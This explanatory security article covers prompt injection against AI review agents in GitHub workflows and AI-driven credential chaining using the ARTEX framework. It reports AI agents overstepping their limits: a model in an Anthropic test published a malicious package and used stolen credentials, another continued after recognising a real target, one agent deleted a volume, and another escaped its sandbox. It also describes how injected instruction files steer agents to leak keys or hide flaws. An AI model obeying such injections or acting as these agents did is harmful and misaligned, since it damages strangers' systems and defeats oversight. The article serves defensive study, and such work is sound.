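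In tests relevant to Google's fix, a request for the API key failed in all five runs on each of three Gemini models when it was in the pull request's description, but succeeded in all five when it was in a `GEMINI.md` file. The researchers had switched the workflow to `pull_request_target`, because otherwise a job from a fork would have had no key to steal. The newer `actions/checkout` should block the usual form of this attack, since by default it doesn't download code from a fork's pull request in a `pull_request_target` job. An owner can override this protection, and it doesn't apply to `pull_request` jobs.

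Some of the attacks involved no credential. In one, the pull request contained a security function with a known kind of flaw, and an instruction file with a note to the reviewer that another team would check that part. Claude followed the instruction and didn't report the flaw, though it reported the flaw when the file was absent. A developer who trusted the review might merge the code, and a deployment job would then publish it with a key the outsider never had access to.

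Tests in simulated environments miss many of these attacks. Isbarov and colleagues ran 69 possible attacks through three established benchmarks. Of the 14 that worked on GitHub, one benchmark predicted four and the other two predicted none. For instance, an agent that searches a simulated machine's disk for a token finds nothing, because no token is stored there.

### How many workflows are exposed

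In September 2026, a search of GitHub found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Code Action, 2,200 that referred to OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 that referred to Google's. These counts don't measure how many of the workflows are vulnerable.

Fendley and colleagues used software that first checks whether an outsider's text can reach an agent, then generates attacks and runs them. They collected 112,568 workflows from repositories active in the year to March 2026, and report that 4,174 of them (3.7%) could be hijacked. In the examples they list, the attacks usually leaked a credential.

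The researchers ran copies of the workflows in private repositories, with fake secrets and permissions they set themselves, instead of attacking the original repositories. This was responsible, but a copy doesn't include every setting of the original. For example, an owner may require approval before any outsider's pull request starts a job, and the workflow file wouldn't show that. So 4,174 is better read as the number of workflows that are unsafe unless something outside the file protects them.

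The findings involve only 15 actions, so a change to one of them could protect many projects. When the team wrote the paper, it had received seven acknowledgements and seven fixes or mitigations.

### What each remedy removes

Isbarov and colleagues compared several remedies on nine attacks that arrive by pull request and five ordinary review tasks:

| Remedy | What it removes | Attacks that still worked | Tasks that still worked |
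| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Run only for trusted authors | The outsider's ability to start the agent | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Let the agent only advise | The agent's ability to merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Don't save the job's token at checkout | A copy of the token on disk | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | Commands that can read credentials | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
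| Delete `.md` files from the downloaded code | The outsider's instruction files | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| The last three together | All of the last three | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| The last three, for trusted authors only | The above, and the outsider's ability to start the agent | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

The author filter stopped all nine attacks because they came from people outside the trusted list. It also leaves those people without a review. A filter that checked only who started the agent would not have stopped the attack on Copilot, because a trusted person started the agent on a stranger's text. The filter also has to check who wrote the text.

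Human approval has the same weakness. TechRepublic reports that in August GitHub began holding suspicious jobs until someone with authority over the repository approves them. The approver can make a good decision only if they see what the agent will read. An outsider can hide text from the approver, as Guan did. Fendley and colleagues describe how an outsider can also show the approver harmless text and then change it before the agent reads it.

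**Read-only tokens.** A stolen read-only job token exposes the code in a private repository but is of little use if the repository is public, since anyone can read it. Restricting the token doesn't limit what a thief can do with the job's other credentials, such as an API key. In the researchers' test, an agent with a read-only token could no longer merge anything, but every attack still achieved its original aim.

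The token in Anthropic's sample workflow can read the code and write comments, so an outsider who steered the agent couldn't use the token to change the project. But Guan's attack extracted credentials through comments, which this token still allows.

**Secrets outside the agent's process.** One line in the workflow stops `actions/checkout` from saving the job's token, with no drawback in the tests. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project that uses the action, with or without an agent. The line removes only that copy of the token, so it did not protect the Gemini key. Gemini CLI had removed the key from the environment of the commands it started, but those commands could still read it from their parent process.

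Removing a secret from a command's environment is therefore not enough when the command can inspect other processes. The secret has to be in a process the agent can't reach. A proxy like Docker's would keep the model's API key from the outsider, although they could still run up the owner's bill by making the agent work.

`GITHUB_TOKEN` usually expires within minutes of a job's start, because most jobs are short. In the attack on Claude Code Security Review, the token may have had little time left once the comment appeared, while the Anthropic API key beside it would have worked until the owner replaced it. But an agent steered by prompt injection can use the token during the job, and any commit it pushes will remain after the token expires.

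### A separate job for the writing

*GitInject* doesn't test the remaining remedy, which is to let the agent decide what to do and have other software carry it out. GitHub recommends a similar separation between untrusted code and secrets. A workflow can give each job different permissions, so the job that runs the agent doesn't need a token with write access.

Suppose a project wants an agent to label new issues. The first job gives the agent the text of the issue, and the agent answers with one word. A second job, which contains no model, checks the word against a list of eight permitted labels and stops if the word isn't on the list. Otherwise, the second job takes the issue's number from GitHub's record of the event, not from the agent, and adds the label with its own token. An outsider who steers the agent can put the wrong label on the issue, but can't use the token for anything else.

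*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes a template from GitHub's official collection that had an AI model summarise new issues. A later step placed the summary directly into a shell command, with `GITHUB_TOKEN` available. If an outsider's issue led the model to include a command in the summary, the shell would run it. The template has since been fixed, but the study found 93 workflows that still used the older version. Moving the step into a separate job without checking the summary first would not have helped, because the new job would have run the same command with the same token.

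A summary is also harder to check than a label, because there is no list of permitted answers. The second job can limit the summary's length, remove links, and pass it to GitHub as data rather than as part of a command. But it can't verify that the summary is accurate or determine whether an odd string in it is a disguised credential.

An agent can leak more of a secret when its answers are less restricted. If it chooses one of eight labels for each issue, it conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per issue, so leaking a random 30-character token, which has about 179 bits, would take 60 issues. A single free-text comment could hold the whole token. In a public repository, the first job's log could also expose it, and the second job has no control over that log. The job that runs the agent should therefore contain no secret that the agent can read, however carefully the second job checks its answers.

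## One credential that leads to others: the ARTEX intrusion

A stolen credential can do more damage than its scope suggests if it gives access to a place where other credentials are stored. The intruder at Railway started with a credential meant only for completing builds, and about a day later was decrypting customers' secrets. In November 2026 Microsoft reported that attackers were using AI agents to move from one credential to others in this way, starting with secrets that developers had published on GitHub.

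### What one leaked key can reach

Suppose a company has an application that compiles sales reports. The application's key can read the sales files and the company's vault, because the application needs a database password from the vault. But the vault also holds credentials for other programs:

```
reporting key
  └─> vault
        ├─> database password
        ├─> mail key
        └─> deployment token
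              └─> build system
                    ├─> backup key
                    └─> cloud administrator key
                          └─> can issue a new reporting key
```

We can work out which credentials a thief could reach by starting with the leaked key and repeatedly adding every credential that can be obtained with those already held. If *N*(*c*) is the set of credentials that a holder of *c* can obtain directly, and *R*ᵢ is the set held after *i* steps, then *R*ᵢ₊₁ contains everything in *R*ᵢ and everything in *N*(*c*) for each *c* in *R*ᵢ. The calculation ends when a step adds nothing.

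| Step | Newly obtained | Total held |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Reporting key | 1 |
| 1 | Database password, mail key, deployment token | 4 |
| 2 | Backup key, cloud administrator key | 6 |
| 3 | Nothing new | 6 |

Whoever holds the reporting key can change the customer database, send mail as the company, delete its backups and shut down its servers. An owner who looked up the key's scope would see only access to some sales files and a vault.

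If the reporting key could read only the database password in the vault, a thief would end up with two credentials instead of six. Moving the deployment token to a different vault would leave the thief with three.

The step shown by the last arrow makes the theft hard to undo. If the company replaces the reporting key after a thief has copied everything, the thief still holds the other five credentials and can use the administrator key to issue another reporting key. The company therefore has to disable the administrator key first.

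The result is an upper bound, because a credential may work only from the company's network, or the thief may not recognise what it gives access to.

### From GitHub to a vault in five minutes

ARTEX is an open-source program for penetration testing, in which a security team tries to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The GitHub user Autumn-27 published it on 26 July 2026, and attackers began using it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The operator gives ARTEX a goal in plain language. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* explains that a planning agent then uses a graph of the systems and weaknesses found so far to assign short tasks. Other agents carry out the tasks and add what they find to the graph, and the planner then assigns more. ARTEX can therefore build a picture much like the one above as it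 moves through a real network.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers using ARTEX to search GitHub for client secrets. A client secret is in effect an application's password. Whoever has it can act as the application in a customer's tenant, the customer's own area of Microsoft's cloud.

The best-known case took five minutes. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an article written in GitGuardian's own voice, gives this sequence:

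1. The agent searched public GitHub and found a client secret.
2. It used the secret to sign in to Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, as a service principal, which is an account for an application.
3. It requested data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's vault service. A batch of requests failed because they used the wrong version of the API.
4. About 28 seconds later, it succeeded with the right version, using the same secrets.

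The agent began taking data from the vault five minutes after it started searching. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that this interval comes from one observed case and is not an average.

GitGuardian's article links the case to ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360 writes that Microsoft attributed it to agentic software in general. The article also states that the agent corrected its requests without human help. Infobae reports more cautiously that Microsoft saw failed requests followed by technical changes and successful requests, and presented this as a sign of how the agents behave. A correction within 28 seconds is most likely an automated retry, but the timing doesn't rule out a person watching. In another ARTEX campaign, the security company CrowdStrike found that a human operator had steered the agents at key decision points.

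The agent probably had the secret value in its context, since it found the value by searching text. The secret worked from outside the victim's network, and anyone who found it on GitHub could have used it. Its permissions came from the roles the owner had given the application, and these included reading a vault.

Stronger employee logins would not have helped either. A service principal signs in without a person, so there is nobody to ask for a second proof of identity. Its sign-in also looks like normal application activity. Across the campaigns Microsoft described, the agents took secrets from Key Vault, access keys for stored files, and keys for AI services, any of which might give access to something else.

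### When the next link belongs to another company

A chain can also cross from a supplier to its customers. In October 2026, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* described how a group it calls Storm-0940 had abused application credentials belonging to ConnectWise, whose backup service connects to customers' Microsoft 365 tenants.

The group also guessed passwords for 327 accounts more than 151,000 times without success, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. But it used four of the stolen application credentials to sign in more than 200 times in under four minutes. In one tenant, an application gave itself the highest administrator role. The attackers also created new secrets that would not expire until 2028. Revoking the original ConnectWise credential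 would not necessarily have disabled these secrets.

Reports differ on the scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the attack gave access to more than 2,250 customer tenants, but Tom's Hardware and NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describe these as tenants the group tried to sign in to. The security company Huntress saw sign-in activity in almost 1,000 tenants and successful sign-ins in more than 300 of them. It also found that the attackers had worked through the tenants in sorted order, which suggested a script with a list of targets. Some of the speed may therefore have come from ordinary automation.

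The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* quotes the FBI's finding that some intrusions went "from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours". The alert may not independently confirm that speed, because Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* reports that the FBI drew on data from Microsoft, which had already given the same figure for Storm-0940.

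Attackers can also use stolen credentials to run the search for more. On the day of the FBI's alert, Amazon described a campaign in which attackers stole keys for AI models and used them to run agents that looked for more keys. In this kind of attack, the owner of the first key loses no other credentials but pays for attacks on strangers.

### What GitGuardian's test shows

To test how well an agent finds secrets, GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository, some in configuration files and others on side branches or in older versions of the code. It then gave the repository to a version of ARTEX that had no dedicated tool for finding secrets. Some prompts told the agent to look for exposed secrets, while others only asked it to assess the repository's security.

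In every run where it investigated, the agent found eight of the nine credentials. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt didn't mention credentials. One of the eight was an AWS key that a developer had committed and then deleted in the next commit. The agent recovered it with programs that developers use every day to search code and its history.

This is good evidence that attackers don't need a special scanner, and it fits GitGuardian's survey, in which only four of about 45 attack frameworks include one. It is weaker evidence about how often agents look for secrets unprompted. Looking for exposed credentials is a normal part of a security assessment, so a prompt that asks for an assessment implicitly asks for that search. An ordinary coding agent asked to fix a bug might not search at all. GitGuardian's article also doesn't give the number of runs, and its result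 excludes runs in which the agent didn't investigate.

If the agent missed the same credential every time, that credential was hidden in a way the agent can't handle. If each run instead missed one of the nine at random, two runs together would have an 8 in 9 chance of finding all nine.

Searching the repository is only a small part of what an attacker has to do. The researchers chose the repository and put secrets in it, whereas the agent in Microsoft's case first had to find one worth searching. GitGuardian also has a commercial reason to emphasise how easily agents find secrets.

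The model declined to use the credentials, so the test doesn't show what an agent would do next. A different model might have used them, and so might the same model if the prompt had presented the work as authorised. ARTEX has no model of its own, so attackers can choose one that doesn't refuse. The FBI found that ARTEX operators mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, partly because of a "lack of observable guardrails" when they present the work as penetration testing. The test also couldn't measure how far a real chain would extend, because nobody used any of the nine credentials to access further systems.

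### A package that collected credentials

An agent can follow a chain of credentials into a stranger's systems without an attacker directing it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which its models broke into real organisations during tests. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs.

The models' task was a capture-the-flag exercise in which they had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the environment. The prompt did not limit where the models could look for the text.

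In one run, the model Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's developers to install a software package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, expecting the fictional company to install it. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a scanner that a security company used to check new packages for malware. The package sent the security company's credentials to a collection point, and the model used them to get into more of that company's systems.

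The model hadn't known this company existed. The chain was possible because the scanner ran strangers' code on a machine where that code could read credentials. The same mistake occurs when a CI job runs an outsider's proposed code change with access to secrets.

Early in the run, the model recognised that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, and never reconsidered. When the scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

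Anthropic considers the three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, although it says Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have. The false statement in the prompt supports the operational explanation. But in another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a real company's database in four runs. In all four, it eventually recognised that the system was real and didn't stop, so a mistaken belief can't fully explain that incident.

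A third, unreleased model did stop once it realised its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from this, because the incidents weren't a controlled comparison.

### Who wanted the credential

In the five-minute case, the agent did what the attacker told it to do, so training a model to follow instructions more faithfully would not have protected the victim. Refusals help only if the attacker has no other model to use.

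An agent can also take a credential because it goes further than its user intended, as the PocketOS agent did when it used a token it had found to delete a volume. The Mythos 5 case is harder to classify because the model was pursuing the goal Anthropic had set, and its instructions didn't exclude any system. It went beyond Anthropic's intentions more clearly than it went beyond the written instructions. Clear limits in the prompt might have prevented the break-in, and a network that was actually closed would have prevented it.

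In the NordLayer case, by contrast, nobody wanted the extra passwords that the assistant read, and it didn't try to use them.

An ARTEX agent can break into a system during a deliberate attack or after escaping from a test. In November, WorkOS, which provides login software for developers, confirmed that an ARTEX agent had broken into one of its internal applications. The operator was a security researcher running a test, and WorkOS said the agent had escaped its isolated environment. WorkOS still had to rotate the credentials for connected services, as it would have after a deliberate attack.

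### How much time an owner has

The five minutes in Microsoft's case began when the agent started its search, not when the secret became public. An owner's time to respond is the time until someone searches for the secret plus the time that person or agent needs to use it. Agents have made the second part very short, and they make frequent searches easier.

Suppose an attacker searches for leaked secrets every *h* minutes, always finds a new one, and reaches the vault five minutes later. The owner publishes a secret by mistake at a random point between searches and revokes it *r* minutes later. The chance that the owner revokes it before the attacker reaches the vault is 1 − (*r* − 5)/*h*, for values of *r* between 5 and *h* + 5. An owner who takes an hour succeeds 96% of the time against a daily search, but only 8% of the time against an hourly one. If the attacker needed three hours to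 reach the vault, the same owner would always be in time.

Many owners take far longer than an hour. Cybernews' *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue* reports that Truffle Security, the company behind the TruffleHog scanner, found more than half a million working credentials in public code. Half had been exposed for over two years. The search couldn't count credentials that owners had already revoked, so the typical leaked secret may not last that long. For the owners of these keys, the difference between three hours and five minutes hardly matters. Faster agents chiefly threaten owners who respond within hours or days, which used to be a reasonable speed.

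Responding within minutes is difficult for a person. GitGuardian advises owners to find out which applications depend on a credential before rotating it. According to Soha, the FBI wants victims to preserve logs before revoking access, but without delaying urgent containment. Owners could prepare by recording which applications depend on each credential and sending logs to a separate system. Software could then revoke a leaked credential as soon as a scanner finds it, though this could cause an outage if the record is wrong.

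If the thief may already have reached the vault, the owner has to treat everything in *R* as stolen, not just the leaked key. GitGuardian also tells owners to look for new keys, accounts and roles that appeared while the key was exposed. In the invented company, the owner would have to replace six credentials and check whether the administrator key was used to issue others.

Attackers' speed may make them easier to detect. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that ARTEX does not try by default to hide its bursts of requests and rapid retries, which stand out in logs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre agrees that such tools are easier to detect, but expects this may change. An alert is also of limited use if the theft is over before anyone reads it.

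The pace can vary within a single attack. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an intrusion in which one stolen identity spent about 15.5 hours exploring the victim's cloud. A second then attempted more than 150 operations to delete resources or collect credentials within 35 minutes. An owner who noticed the exploration would have had far more time to act than one who waited for the first deletion. Locks on some resources limited the damage without anyone having to respond.

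The most reliable way to gain time is to avoid publishing any long-lived secret. Microsoft recommends managed identities for services that support them, according to Infobae. The cloud platform then handles an application's login, so developers have no client secret to put in their code. If an application still needs a secret, limiting that secret's access to the one vault entry the application uses protects the other entries, even if nobody notices a leak.
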